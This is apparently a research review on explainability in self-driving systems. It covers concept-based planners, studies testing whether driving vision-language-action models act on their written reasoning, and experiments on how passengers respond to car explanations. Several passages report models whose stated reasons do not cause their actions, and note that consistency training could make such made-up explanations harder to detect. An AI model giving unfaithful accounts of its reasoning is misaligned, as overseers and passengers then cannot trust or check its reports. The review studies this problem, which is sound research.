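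### Between post hoc and built in

CW-Net starts from a finished planner, as a post hoc method does, and turns it into one with a built-in explanation. It could work with many networks that have an encoder and a final layer that scores the options. It is still model-specific in the sense used here, because it needs the planner's activations and retrains the planner's last stage. According to The Rundown, the team has tested it on only one type of planner.

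The concept scores give a local explanation of each decision. If the reward layer is simple enough to read, its weights also give a global explanation of how the planner values each concept. They don't explain how it recognises a concept, because the encoder remains as opaque as before. Rudin describes a range from fully transparent models to models with only light constraints, and CW-Net is nearer the latter.

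An outside investigator could not add CW-Net to a commercial car after a crash, because that requires the original network, a very large set of labelled scenes and enough test driving to show that the wrapped planner is safe. Even with all of these, the investigator would learn how the new planner makes decisions, not why the old one changed lanes. A manufacturer that wants this kind of explanation has to install the wrapper before the car goes on the road.

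## When the car states its reasons, are they why it acted?

A passenger who asks why the car moved over would probably prefer a sentence to a set of concept scores. A driving VLA can write one, such as "Nudge right due to the stopped truck blocking the left side", before it plans a trajectory. That sentence may not be the reason for the move, because the model still has the camera images when it plans and could plan the same trajectory whatever it had written. In CW-Net, by contrast, the planner's last stage receives only concept scores, so its choice has to depend on them.

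### From captions to reasons written in advance

BDD-X, a dataset that Jinkyu Kim and colleagues published in 2018, was an early source of written driving explanations. People watched videos of human drivers and described what each driver did and why, for instance that the car slowed because the light had turned red. A network then learned to write similar sentences about new videos. The people who wrote the descriptions had not been driving, so their reasons were guesses, and a network trained on them learns to write plausible reasons whether or not they are true. Kim and colleagues tried to make the sentences more faithful to the network that controlled the car by training the network that wrote them to attend to the same parts of the image. The text still had no influence on the driving, because the control network had already produced its command.

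Later models write the reason first. EMMA, for example, sets out a four-part rationale before it outputs any points of its path (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026, *VLADriveBench*). Developers hope that this text, called a chain of thought, will improve the driving, as it often improves language models' answers to hard questions, and that people will be able to check it. As a reason for doubt, *VLADriveBench* cites tests of language models in which misleading cues in a question shifted the answers by up to 36%, although the written reasoning did not mention the cues.

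### How the text can reach the trajectory

A driving VLA works in two steps:

$$c\sim p(c\mid x),\qquad a\sim p(a\mid c,x)$$

Here *x* is everything the model receives (camera images, the car's recent motion and any route instruction), *c* is the text it writes, and *a* is the trajectory. Because the second step also uses *x*, the model can learn to compute the trajectory from *x* alone. The text and the trajectory may still agree, because the model derives both from *x*.

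*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) defines a strict standard in which the images can influence the trajectory only through the text the model writes. If someone overwrites "lane keeping" with "turn right", the car must plan a right turn. No practical model could fully meet this standard, because a sentence does not contain the exact position of the kerb. A more realistic question is how much of the trajectory depends on what the text means.

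Whether a car's stated reasons are why it acted may depend on how its model connects text to planning. In AutoVLA, one network generates text and then selects small movements one at a time from a fixed list. All of that text is part of the input for each movement.

Nvidia's Alpamayo models write a single sentence, which Nvidia calls a chain of causation. A separate trajectory generator then uses the language model's internal values for both the images and the sentence. The two versions are Alpamayo-R1, which Nvidia later renamed Alpamayo 1, and the newer Alpamayo-1.5.

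ORION answers three rounds of questions, describing the scene, identifying important objects and choosing an action. It compresses the result into one list of numbers, called a planning token. A separate planner, which never receives the words, turns this token into a trajectory.

In some models, such as OmniDrive, the planning component does not receive the written reasoning, so an engineer can tell without an experiment that the text cannot have caused the trajectory.

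### Editing the reason and leaving the road unchanged

Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, tested AutoVLA, ORION and both Alpamayo models. They let each model write its reasoning, replaced the text with an edited version, and let the model plan again from the same images, motion data and random seed. They used five edits:

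| Edit | Example of the model's text | Text after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Mistake: a language model rewrites the decision | "Nudge left due to the stopped truck blocking the right side" | The same sentence with left and right exchanged |
| Negate: a template reverses the decision | "Stop to yield to the pedestrian in the crosswalk" | The path is clear, so the car should keep its speed |
| Swap: a decision from another scene replaces the original | "Slow down due to upcoming speed bumps" | "Accelerate to maintain following distance to the lead vehicle" |
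| Filler: meaningless characters replace the text | Any | Dots and line breaks of the same length |
| Delete: the text disappears | Any | Nothing |

A network may react to any change of wording, even one that leaves the meaning alone. Manalu and colleagues therefore also gave each model a paraphrase of its own text, and subtracted the effect of the paraphrase from the effect of the edit in the same scene:

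$$\Delta_T(s)=D\bigl(a_T(s),\,a_{\text{self}}(s)\bigr)-D\bigl(a_{\text{paraphrase}}(s),\,a_{\text{self}}(s)\bigr)$$

*D* is the average distance between matching points on two trajectories, and $a_{\text{self}}$ is the trajectory the model plans from its unedited text. If an edit moves the trajectory by 0.7 metres and a paraphrase moves it by 0.1 metres, Δ is 0.6 metres.

To judge whether such a number is large, the researchers also blanked out all the camera images and measured how far the trajectory moved. They used 799 scenes from a dataset called DriveLM and 349 events from Nvidia's PhysicalAI-AV, and ran each test with three random seeds. The table gives the average effects in metres:

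| Model and dataset | Delete | Filler | Swap | Mistake | Negate | Cameras blanked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 0.450 | 0.393 | 0.012 | 0.196 | 0.016 | 2.37 |
| ORION, DriveLM | 0.178 | 0.194 | 0.022 | −0.018 | 0.107 | 2.41 |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.667 | 0.440 | 0.112 | 0.261 | 0.037 | 2.58 |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.219 | 0.027 | 0.070 | 0.483 | 0.101 | 3.24 |
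| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.005 | 0.098 | 0.475 | 0.639 | 0.600 | 3.28 |

AutoVLA and ORION depend more on whether text is present than on what it means. On average across the two models, deleting the text or replacing it with dots had 15.65% of the effect of blanking the cameras, while edits that changed the decision stated in the text had 3.26%. For ORION, rewriting that decision moved the trajectory slightly less than a paraphrase that kept the meaning. AutoVLA showed the same pattern on both datasets, so it is not specific to one set of roads.

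Alpamayo-1.5 responds to meaning. The three edits that changed its decision had 14.48% to 19.46% of the effect of blanking the cameras. Alpamayo-R1 responded strongly to only one of these edits, the one that rewrote the decision.

With its text deleted, Alpamayo-1.5 planned nearly the same trajectory as with its own sentence, after allowing for the change that a paraphrase alone causes. A false sentence can change the car's path, but the sentence the model writes seems to add little to what it already gets from the images. The sentence may still play a part, because the images and the sentence may each be enough on their own, like the two red lights at the junction.

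### Is the effect weak or strong?

Manalu and colleagues conclude that Alpamayo-1.5's stated reasoning is only weakly coupled to its driving. Nguyen and colleagues at Uber tested the same model and called its reasoning "strongly causal". The two groups disagree more about what to compare the model with than about the model itself.

Blanking every camera is a severe comparison because it removes even the road from view. Rewriting the decision moved Alpamayo-1.5's trajectory by 0.64 metres on average and by 2.09 metres at its end point. That average is close to the 0.66 metres from erasing a bus in the study by Panda and colleagues, although the two studies used different versions of the model, different scenes and different camera inputs.

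An average distance also has no direction, so a car that speeds up when the text calls for braking would count as proof that the text matters. Nguyen and colleagues measured the direction of the change in the driving simulator CARLA. On an empty street with a green light, they replaced the model's text with a sentence about a pedestrian or a car in the way. Alpamayo-1.5's planned travel distance over two seconds fell by 0.35 metres for the pedestrian and 0.39 metres for the car. Text that called for acceleration raised it by 0.08 metres. As a check, they put the model's own text back through the same procedure, and this changed nothing in any of 24 experiments.

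These small changes add up when the car drives on its own plans. After 5.9 seconds with the sentence about the car, it had covered 20.1 metres less than usual, about a third of the route.

The researchers then put real obstacles on the simulated road and inserted text that described the road as clear. The car always stopped without this text, but with it, the car hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four runs and a pedestrian in the centre of the lane in three of four. The text had no effect when a stopped car filled the lane. Four runs per obstacle is a small sample. The Alpamayo models also learned from real roads, so they may have relied on the text more because CARLA's images were unfamiliar. Nguyen and colleagues therefore treat these effect sizes as upper limits.

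ORION learned to drive in CARLA, so unfamiliar images cannot explain its results. The researchers inserted one of its own texts, which had led to braking, throughout another drive, and this shortened the planned distance by 0.437 metres on average. The same words in random order shortened it by 0.429 metres. Repeating the single word "depicts" shortened it by 0.846 metres, and a text that called for acceleration made the car brake more. ORION's text influences its driving, but apparently through learned responses to wording that are unrelated to the meaning a reader would understand.

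Yet ORION's text matched its driving better than Alpamayo-1.5's did. When a stopped car blocked the lane 10 to 20 metres ahead, the text matched the planned speed 92% of the time for ORION and 13% for Alpamayo-1.5. Timing explains some of the difference, because Alpamayo-1.5 braked early and was already moving slowly while its text still called for braking. But a match does not show that the stated reasons caused the driving, since ORION's text and trajectory match because both respond to the stopped car.

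The crashes point to a conflict between faithful explanations and safety. If the text controls the car, a hallucinated speed bump stops it. Alpamayo-1.5 got stuck on a quiet suburban street in all four attempts while its text mentioned nonexistent obstacles. It finished the route every time once the researchers supplied text calling for acceleration. If the text does not control the car, such errors are harmless, but the text does not explain the car's actions.

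Nguyen and colleagues found effects three to five times weaker in Alpamayo-R1 than in Alpamayo-1.5. They attribute the gap to the newer model's reinforcement learning, which rewarded agreement between text and action. Manalu and colleagues describe this training as the only difference between the two versions. But according to Nguyen and colleagues, Alpamayo-1.5 also has a stronger underlying model and learned from more data, so the comparison cannot show how much the reward contributed.

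### The decoupling hypothesis

If a model's trajectory does not come from its text, it has to come from something else in the input. Song, Huai and colleagues (2025), in *More Than Meets the Eye?*, found that it came mostly from the car's own motion. They assembled about 50,000 driving situations from nuPlan, a set of recorded drives, and had GPT-4.1 write reasoning that fitted what the human driver did next. Then they trained versions of the same 7-billion-parameter model with different parts of the data missing, and scored the three-second plans out of 100. The open-loop score compares each plan with the human's path, and the closed-loop score comes from a simulation in which the model drives:

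| What the model had | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score |
|---|---|---|
| Images, motion and route data, written reasoning | 92.56 | 92.38 |
| Images, motion and route data | 92.58 | 92.60 |
| Motion and route data only | 92.92 | 92.54 |
| Images and written reasoning only | 54.56 | 79.19 |

A driving model that received no visual input and wrote no reasoning performed as well as one that had full input and wrote out its reasoning. Song and colleagues propose the Reasoning-Planning Decoupling Hypothesis, according to which current training produces reasoning as a by-product that does not cause the plan.

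The table alone does not establish this. It shows that learning to write reasons did not improve the planning, but a model that writes reasons may still use them. The blind model's score also shows that the test does little to reward the use of visual input or reasoning. Over the next three seconds, a car mostly carries on as it was going, and the other road users in the simulation only replayed their recorded movements.

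Manalu and colleagues make the first of these objections. Song and colleagues did edit the text of a finished model in one test, although Manalu and colleagues say they never did. Replacing the decision in the model's reasoning with an incompatible one from another scene lowered the open-loop score only from 92.56 to 92.39. Replacing the images with a contradictory scene lowered it to 92.36, a similarly small drop. This score is a less sensitive measure than the distance between two trajectories, but it is very unlikely to have stayed this high if the model had acted on the false decisions.

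Song and colleagues changed the motion data so that it contradicted the images, adding a false sideways velocity equal to 10% of the car's speed. The end of the planned path moved by 5.89 metres on average, more than twice as far as it would have if the model had treated the false velocity as real. They also mirrored the car's recent path, so that a drift to the left became a drift to the right. The model then planned to go right while its text still gave correct reasons for going left, and the researchers found this contradiction in every sample they inspected.

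Reinforcement learning did not restore the connection between reasoning and plan in the models that Song and colleagues trained. Their rewards covered the plan's position and speed and the answer's format, but not whether the plan matched the reasoning. Alpamayo-1.5, whose training did reward such a match, responds to the meaning of its text. Song and colleagues therefore go too far in regarding the problem as fundamental to how developers currently adapt these models to driving. The hypothesis fits their models and largely fits ORION, but it does not hold for every driving VLA.

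### Removing the object that the reason mentions

Editing the text shows whether the trajectory depends on it. To test whether the text depends on the road scene, Manalu and colleagues erased the object that a model had named as its reason. They did this for 157 objects named by Alpamayo-1.5, 164 by Alpamayo-R1 and 104 by AutoVLA. Five people rated three image editors, and the researchers used the best one, which scored 4.61 out of 5 and also removed shadows and reflections. The models then wrote new reasoning and planned new trajectories from the edited images.

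None of the new texts referred to the erased object as if it were still there. This is encouraging, because a model that only produced common driving reasons would sometimes have mentioned it anyway. However, the trajectory did not always change with the text. In one scene, Alpamayo-1.5's original explanation was that it would nudge right because of a stopped truck. With the truck erased, the explanation changed to nudging left because of a vehicle entering from the right, but the trajectory stayed about the same. Manalu and colleagues inspected all the cases by hand, but they give only examples of such contradictions and don't report how often they occurred.

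Jain, Mahindrakar and colleagues (2026) note in *Seeing Is Not Steering* that, conversely, a change to the image can alter the car's action without changing the stated reason.

### Does "left" mean left?

Manalu and colleagues also made a simpler comparison, without editing anything. They selected the scenes in which a model had written that it would move left or right, and checked whether its trajectory ended on that side. AutoVLA's did in 187 of 202 scenes on DriveLM and in 66 of 74 on PhysicalAI-AV. Alpamayo-1.5's did in only 71 of 155 scenes and Alpamayo-R1's in 59 of 121, close to the half expected by chance.

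The shape of the road could account for part of this mismatch. The end point of a trajectory shows where the car will be relative to the direction it faces now. On a bend with a radius of 600 metres, a car that keeps to its lane for 60 metres ends up about 3 metres to one side:

$$\text{sideways shift}\approx\frac{(\text{distance})^2}{2\times\text{radius}}=\frac{60^2}{2\times 600}=3\text{ m}$$

If the road bends gently to the left and the car moves half a metre to the right to pass a parked truck, the trajectory still ends 2.5 metres to the left. The method would then count an accurate text as a contradiction. The Alpamayo texts that Manalu and colleagues quote describe nudges of this kind. A car may also pass the truck and return to the middle of its lane before the trajectory ends, which leaves no sideways shift to measure. The researchers report no correction for either effect.

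One reported figure seems to rule this out. For Alpamayo-1.5, the median end points of the "left" and "right" trajectories were only 0.01 metres apart, and bends in both directions should roughly cancel out in a median. But chance variation could still hide small nudges. If bends scatter the end points by about 5 metres, the difference between two medians of some 77 scenes each would typically vary by about a metre by chance, which is about the difference that half-metre nudges to the left and right would produce.

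AutoVLA's text and trajectory may agree because both follow the driving instruction it receives, which can name a turn in advance. Its "left" and "right" trajectories ended 7.06 metres apart on DriveLM, which suggests turns at junctions more than nudges within a lane. A shared instruction would explain why the text and trajectory agree so well in a model that was mostly unaffected by edits to its decisions.

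Some of Alpamayo-1.5's contradictions are probably real. In the scene with the erased truck, the direction in the text changed from right to left on the same stretch of road, so a bend cannot explain why the trajectory did not follow. A better test would use the edited sentences that swap left and right, and measure which way the trajectory moved after each swap. The bend would be the same in the trajectories before and after the swap, so its effect would cancel out.

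### Reasons taken from a rule-based planner

One proposed remedy is to train the model on better reasons. In most training data, such as BDD-X, people or language models wrote the reasons after the event. *Neuro-Symbolic Drive* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) instead takes the reasons from three traditional planners that choose a path by explicit rules. The researchers recorded each planner's steps in simulation and turned the record into text that gives the scene, the rule or safety constraint that applied, the options the planner considered, and the decision. They then trained a 4-billion-parameter model to write this text, followed by the planner's trajectory.

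With three cameras, the average error over three seconds fell from 0.47 metres without reasoning to 0.26 metres with detailed reasoning. The share of plans with a large error fell from 8.30% to 6.40%. With eight cameras, the average error fell from 0.54 to 0.26 metres.

Gao and colleagues argue that the reasoning is connected to the motion "by construction". This is true of the planners that produced the training examples, since their rules chose the path, but it does not carry over to the model trained on those examples. That model receives the images as well as its own text, so it could learn to predict the trajectory from the images and to write the text as a separate task. The better scores do not establish that it uses the text to choose the trajectory, because training it to write about the right constraints might improve how it processes the scene even if it never used the finished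 text.

The main evaluation measured only how closely the trajectories matched the planners'. The edits that Manalu and colleagues used would directly test whether the car acts on its stated reasons. An engineer could change "the gap is too short" to "the gap is long enough" and see whether the car still waits.

### Decisions as commitments

Zhang, Shum and Breckon (2026), in *Commit2Drive*, tackle the connection itself. Their model states one of four decisions about speed together with a target, such as slowing to 4 metres per second. They call this a commitment, because a fixed rule can check it against the planned trajectory. The rule compares the current speed $v_0$ with the speed at the end of the three-second plan, $v_{\text{end}}$:

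$$\Phi(a)=\begin{cases}\text{stop} & \text{if } v_{\text{end}}<0.5\text{ m/s}\\ \text{slow} & \text{if } v_{\text{end}}-v_0<-1\text{ m/s}\\ \text{accelerate} & \text{if } v_{\text{end}}-v_0>1\text{ m/s}\\ \text{keep speed} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

In an ordinary recording, each scene has one decision and one trajectory, so a planner can learn to produce the trajectory from the images without using the decision. To remove this shortcut, Zhang and colleagues kept the recorded path for every scene but changed the speed along it, creating a trajectory for each of the other decisions that would be safe and legal there. The same images then appear with several trajectories, and the planner needs the stated decision to determine which one to produce.

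In MindDrive, the model that Commit2Drive builds on, the stated decision did not match the planned trajectory in 83.5% of frames. In Commit2Drive, the mismatch was 1.8%, measured on ten simulated routes. When Commit2Drive was trained without the additional trajectories, the mismatch rose to 25.0%.

They also tested Commit2Drive by forcing its decision to a different value. The trajectory followed the new decision in at least 99% of frames, compared with 27% to 30% for MindDrive. MindDrive's decision only selects among seven candidate trajectories, which were nearly identical in most scenes, so it could hardly have done better. Commit2Drive also drove somewhat better, scoring 78.50 on a standard simulator test against 73.24 for MindDrive on the same computer. MindDrive's developers, however, had reported 78.04.

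Zhang and colleagues also tested SimLingo, a model trained to follow spoken-style instructions. Its trajectory followed an outside instruction in nearly all frames, but followed the model's own commentary far less often when the researchers forced that commentary to a different decision. A car that follows a person's instructions may therefore still not act on its own commentary.

Commit2Drive's commitments have a drawback for passengers. The model makes a new plan at every step, so someone who read "slow to 4 metres per second" would often see the car do something else. In 52.4% of frames, what the car did over the next three seconds differed from the stated decision.

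A commitment describes what the car is about to do, not why. The intervention showed that this statement controls the planned speed. Before deciding, the model receives a list of facts from its own perception, such as a red light ahead, and a passenger might assume the red light is the reason for the decision. To confirm that, an engineer would have to change the fact and see whether the decision changes.

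### Rewarding text and action that fit together

Foutter and colleagues want a model's stated reasons to fit the scene and its trajectory to follow from those reasons. They first checked two versions of Alpamayo, one from before reinforcement learning and one from after. An annotator compared the reasons each version gave on 200 samples and judged whether they fitted the scene. Reinforcement learning often improved the trajectory even when the stated reasons were no better or had become worse.

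Their remedy is a second model, called Pinocchio, that examines five pairs of items, for example whether the description fits the image, whether the justification fits the description, and whether the trajectory carries out the stated manoeuvre. A perfectly consistent answer passes every check:

$$F=\prod_{(u,v)}R(u,v)$$

*R(u, v)* is 1 if the two items fit together and 0 otherwise, so a single failure makes *F* zero. Pinocchio estimates how likely each pair is to fit, and further training rewards the driving model for consistent answers. Foutter and colleagues report that this improved faithfulness by 4% over rewarding only agreement between text and action, and by 18% over rewarding only accurate trajectories.

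Faithfulness in this result means consistency, a weaker standard than the one they began with. They prove that a model that meets the stricter standard is always consistent, but point out that a consistent model may not meet the stricter standard. A model can compute its trajectory from the images and make up a perfectly consistent explanation for it. Training that rewards consistency might even make such explanations harder to detect.

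In another test, the model responded 1.6 times as much as a leading model to rare hazards edited into images. Because this test changes the road scene, it is better evidence than a driving score. It shows that the text and the trajectory both react to the hazard, but each could do so independently of the other. Showing that the hazard affects the trajectory through the text requires editing the text and checking whether the trajectory changes.

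*Drive the Thoughts* (2026) proposes a related monitor that checks, while the car is driving, whether the planned trajectory matches the stated manoeuvre. This could catch a car that writes "left" but plans to go right. It would flag nothing in most scenes with ORION, since ORION's text usually fits its driving.

### Checking stated facts outside the planner

Jain and colleagues avoid the problem by using one model to describe the scene and another to drive. The first, a vision-language model, lists facts such as the colour of the traffic light, the gap to the vehicle ahead and the distance the car can travel before it has to stop. The planner, which stays unchanged, proposes 32 paths. A fixed rule then removes every path that conflicts with a stated fact, and the planner chooses the best of the rest. Whenever the rule changes the car's path, an engineer can look up which fact caused the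 change.

On a set of difficult scenes, the check raised the driving score from 41.2 to 43.6 out of 100. With facts from a different scene, the score was 3.5 points lower, so the content of the facts affects the driving. A control switched to the planner's second choice in the same frames without consulting any facts. The check with the real facts scored 2.0 points higher than this control, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.1 to 4.2, so part of the gain may come from abandoning the planner's first choice at the right moments. With perfectly accurate facts, the margin was 3.6 points and clearly above zero.

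A learned component that ranks the paths also received the same facts. It changed its choice in more than a third of frames when the facts were missing, so it was using them. But they didn't improve the driving, which scored 35.5 with the facts and 36.7 without them.

The rule's reasons are faithful, because the named fact did remove the path, but many of them are wrong. In the 1,221 frames where the check changed the path, the stated fact matched the simulator only 40% of the time. An engineer can at least compare a wrong reason with the map and find the error. Like the safety shield, the rule explains why the car did not take a path, but not why the planner chose one of the remaining paths over the others.

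## Do explanations help people understand and predict the car?

Even a faithful explanation of a lane change does not help a passenger who hears it too late or draws the wrong conclusion from it. Researchers test whether explanations help by comparing different messages on people in a simulator, in a real car or watching a video. The results depend heavily on what they measure.

### What the studies measure

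Suppose a car tells its passenger that it is moving left because of a stopped van. Researchers could measure the effect of this message in at least five ways:

| Measure | What researchers ask or record | What a better result shows |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | What will the car do the next time a van blocks its lane? | The passenger can anticipate the car |
| Cause | Would the car have moved if the van had not been there? | The passenger knows the real reason |
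| Trust | Would you rely on this car here? | The passenger is more willing to rely on it |
| Workload | How much effort did it take to follow the messages? | The messages are easier to process |
| Comfort | How safe or anxious did you feel? | The ride feels better |

Only the first two test the passenger's mental model. They take more work because the researchers have to find out the right answer, either by running the planner on another scene or by establishing why it acted. Most of the driving studies below measured trust, comfort or driving performance instead.

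Higher trust does not show that people understand the car. For example, a passenger might rate their trust at 6 out of 10 both for an ordinary lane change, which the car handles well, and for one beside a motorcycle, which the car tends to overlook. Explanation A raises trust to 8 in both situations. Explanation B raises it to 8 for the ordinary lane change and lowers it to 2 beside the motorcycle. With B, the passenger has learned when to be careful, but researchers who compared only average trust would wrongly choose A, because the average is 8 with A and 5 with B.

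Researchers call trust calibrated when it matches what the system can do. Tekkesinoglu, Habibovic and Kunze (2024) note in their review, *Advancing Explainable Autonomous Vehicle Systems*, that too much trust is particularly dangerous for a driver who has to supervise the car, because it can reduce attention to the road.

### "The car is braking" or "Obstacle ahead"

*Why did my car just do that?* (Koo, Kwac and colleagues, 2014), an early and influential experiment, compared messages about what a car was doing with messages about why. In a simulator, 64 students drove a 12 km course themselves, but the car braked automatically for hazards such as debris or a jaywalker. One group heard no message, the second heard a "how" message ("Car is braking"), the third a "why" message ("Obstacle ahead"), and the fourth both ("Car is braking due to obstacle ahead").

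Students who heard only the "how" message drove over the edge of the road 2.81 times on average, compared with 1.06 for those who heard the combined message. Koo and colleagues suggest that "Car is braking" made drivers feel that the car was in charge, so they steered less carefully. The combined message led to the safest driving but also the most negative feelings. The researchers attribute these feelings to mental overload, though they did not measure workload.

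The better driving that the abstract reports for "why" messages appears only in comparison with the "how" message alone. When there was no "how" message, hearing the reason made no difference to how often students left the road. Students who heard a reason rated the car higher on a scale that combined "intelligent", "helpful", "dominant" and "reliable" (24.3 against 21.4).

The driving result is also fragile. The researchers examined six measures of safe driving, including collisions and speeding, and found an effect on only one. If the measures were independent, at least one would show a result this strong by chance about 6% of the time.

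Although the paper's title is about improving "driver understanding", none of its measures tests understanding. A student could drive more carefully after hearing "Obstacle ahead" without knowing what the car would brake for next time. The message also describes the road rather than how the braking system works, so the experiment shows how people respond to a plausible reason, but not whether a more faithful one would help them more.

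### Showing what the car detects

A car can also show its passengers what it has detected and leave them to work out why it acts as it does. *What and When to Explain?* (Kim, Yeo and colleagues, 2023) tested this on real roads, using mixed reality to add graphics to the passengers' view. The study compared displays of what the vehicle perceived, displays of its attention, and a combination of the two. Some passengers' displays stayed on throughout, while others' appeared only in risky situations.

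Showing what the car perceived improved perceived usability, trust, the sense of safety and situational awareness without adding mental burden, even though the display gave no causes. According to *Incorporating Explanations into Human-Machine Interfaces for Trust and Situation Awareness* (Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel, 2024), the study used a "wizard" experimenter, which usually means a person who secretly plays the part of the automated system. If that person was driving, neither kind of display could have shown why the car moved as it did. The passengers' reactions would still be evidence about the displays, but not about whether people can learn a planner's reasons from them.

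Situational awareness means knowing what is happening around the car. A passenger can know that there is a van ahead without knowing whether the planner is responding to it. Not knowing this could have been dangerous in the CW-Net test, where the car detected a cyclist but its planner did not receive that information. A screen showing every detected object would have displayed the cyclist and reassured the driver when caution was needed.

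Displays in production cars have mostly shown what the car perceives and the path it plans to take. Omeiza (2022), in *Providing and Assessing Intelligible Explanations in Autonomous Driving*, observed that some automated vehicles showed their occupants this information but did not answer "why", "why not" or "what if" questions. Seeing the planned path lets passengers predict that the car is about to move left, but not whether it would also move left for a parked car or a slow cyclist.

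Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, also puts information on the outside of its cars. A roof display can show a pedestrian symbol to people in front of the car and to drivers behind it. Atakishiyev and colleagues suggest that a driver behind may read the symbol as "Waymo is stopping because it is yielding to the pedestrians". But the symbol does not show why the car stopped, and the driver would probably read it the same way if the car had stopped for a red light while someone happened to be crossing.

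### When detail reveals mistakes

More detailed messages make it easier for passengers to notice the car's mistakes. A passenger who sees a van can tell that "stopping for a bus" is wrong, but "stopping for a vehicle" would be true even if the car had mistaken the van for a bus. In *A Transparency Paradox?*, Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2024) tested how passengers respond to such mistakes. Each of the 39 participants wore a virtual reality headset and took three simulated rides through a city, lasting about four or five minutes each.

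On one ride, the spoken messages were vague. They called every moving object except a pedestrian a "vehicle" and every traffic light a "traffic sign", which hid any errors. On the other two, the messages were specific, and one of 22 or 12 of 24 contained an error, such as calling a pedestrian a cyclist. The errors never affected the driving, which was safe and legal on every ride. Afterwards, the passengers rated their feelings from 1 to 7. During the rides, they could also press a button when they felt confused, anxious or unsafe:

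| Average per passenger | Vague messages | Specific, 1 of 22 wrong | Specific, 12 of 24 wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling of safety | 4.89 | 4.93 | 3.86 |
| Anxiety | 2.81 | 2.79 | 3.93 |
| Wish to take over | 2.79 | 3.31 | 3.87 |
| Button presses | 2.26 | 1.64 | 4.90 |

Frequent errors made passengers significantly more anxious than vague messages or a single error did. One passenger wanted to look at the buildings but kept watching the road to make sure the car was making the right decisions. Passengers also wanted to take over significantly more with frequent errors than with vague messages, but not significantly more than with a single error.

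In the preprint's abstract, Omeiza and colleagues write that vague explanations lowered feelings of safety. The results do not support this, because the difference from the ride with one error was 0.04 points and not statistically significant. In the journal version, Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2025) write more cautiously that hiding the errors did not make passengers feel safer than specific messages with few errors did.

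Passengers felt about as safe on the ride where the messages concealed any mistakes as on the ride where they were detailed and almost always right, which is a good reason not to treat comfort as understanding. Omeiza and colleagues also cite research in which placebo explanations had positive effects similar to real ones. A company that chose its messages by how calm passengers felt would have no reason to prefer informative ones.

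The anxiety was not justified in this simulation, because the researchers had put errors in the messages but not in the driving. In a real car, a message that wrongly says a green light is switched off may be a sign of a fault that could affect the next junction. A passenger without a steering wheel can do little about it, but a safety driver can prepare to brake.

### Wrong explanations of good driving

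People who hear a wrong explanation may also think less of the driving. In *What Did My Car Say?*, Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (2024) showed 232 people nine simulated driving scenes, each in three versions with identical driving but different explanations. When the car braked for a pedestrian, for example, the accurate message was "Braking, a pedestrian is crossing the road." The second version gave the wrong reason, a cyclist. The third also gave the wrong action, "Merging right, a cyclist is crossing the road."

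| Average rating (0 to 10, except where shown) | Accurate | Wrong reason | Wrong action and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the explanation | 6.38 | 3.13 | 2.20 |
| Comfort in relying on the car | 4.59 | 3.48 | 2.71 |
| Confidence in the car's driving ability | 5.16 | 3.68 | 2.84 |
| Would rely on the car instead of taking control | 36.5% | 24.3% | 16.0% |

Confidence in the car's driving fell by almost half from the first column to the last, even though the car drove the same way each time. It fell further when the action the message wrongly reported would have caused a crash. Participants may have been reasoning sensibly, although the researchers call the drop in confidence surprising. If the message comes from the same system that drives, a car that mistakes a pedestrian for a cyclist may well misjudge where the pedestrian will go. In Tempe, the Uber car's changing labels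 for the woman contributed to a fatal crash. If a separate program writes the messages, its mistakes are little evidence of how well the car drives, but participants couldn't know which kind of system they were watching.

The effect may not be the same size on ordinary rides. Participants saw the same scene with a right and a wrong explanation, which made the mistakes easy to notice, and their only task was to watch and rate. Their average age was 23.6, and many were students taking part for course credit.

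A more serious limit is that participants could check every explanation against the road. They could notice when a message called a pedestrian a cyclist, but they could not have noticed if it named a real pedestrian when the planner had braked for a shadow. Kaufman and colleagues mention earlier work by Cabitza and colleagues in which non-experts tended to believe an AI system even when its explanations were wrong. A driving VLA that gives plausible but unfaithful reasons would probably receive ratings close to those in the first column.

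### Can people predict the system better?

Few experiments test whether people can predict what a system will do, and the results for heat maps are discouraging. Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, tested heat maps with an image classifier. The maps helped people learn some of the features the network was sensitive to, but gave them very limited help in predicting its output for new images. In *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* (2018), people tried to predict the moves of a program that played Pacman. Maps that marked the important objects helped no more than plain screenshots.

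Neither system drove a car, but there is reason to expect the same problem on the road. A heat map of one lane change might highlight a van, but to predict the next lane change, a passenger also needs to know how close a van has to be to affect the decision and what the planner does when the other lane is busy. In the CW-Net studies, by contrast, people who saw named concepts predicted the car's behaviour better, although a person was driving in some of the recordings.

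### Local, global or both

Global explanations should be better suited to prediction, since they cover many situations. Huber, Weitz and colleagues, in *Local and Global Explanations of Agent Behavior*, compared them with local ones, again using Pacman. They trained three programs with different goals. One played for points, one played only to eat power pills, and one gave high priority to avoiding ghosts.

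The 133 participants watched five short clips of each program. Half saw clips of high-stakes moments selected by HIGHLIGHTS, and the other half saw clips chosen at random. Some people in each half also saw heat maps of what the program was attending to. The clips served as a global explanation and the heat maps as a local one.

People who saw the selected clips were significantly better at naming the objects that influenced each program's decisions. When the clips had no heat maps, they were also better at choosing which of two programs should play on their behalf. This choice is a more useful test of trust than a rating because one program scored more points and was therefore the correct choice. A driving study could similarly ask passengers which of two cars they would take through a busy city centre.

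Adding heat maps made no significant difference, though people who saw them with the selected clips tended to describe the programs' strategies somewhat better. One participant did not know whether to prefer a program that "looked" around the whole board or one that focused on a small area. A passenger shown a heat map of the road could have the same difficulty, since it isn't obvious whether a good driver's map should highlight a wide area or a small one.

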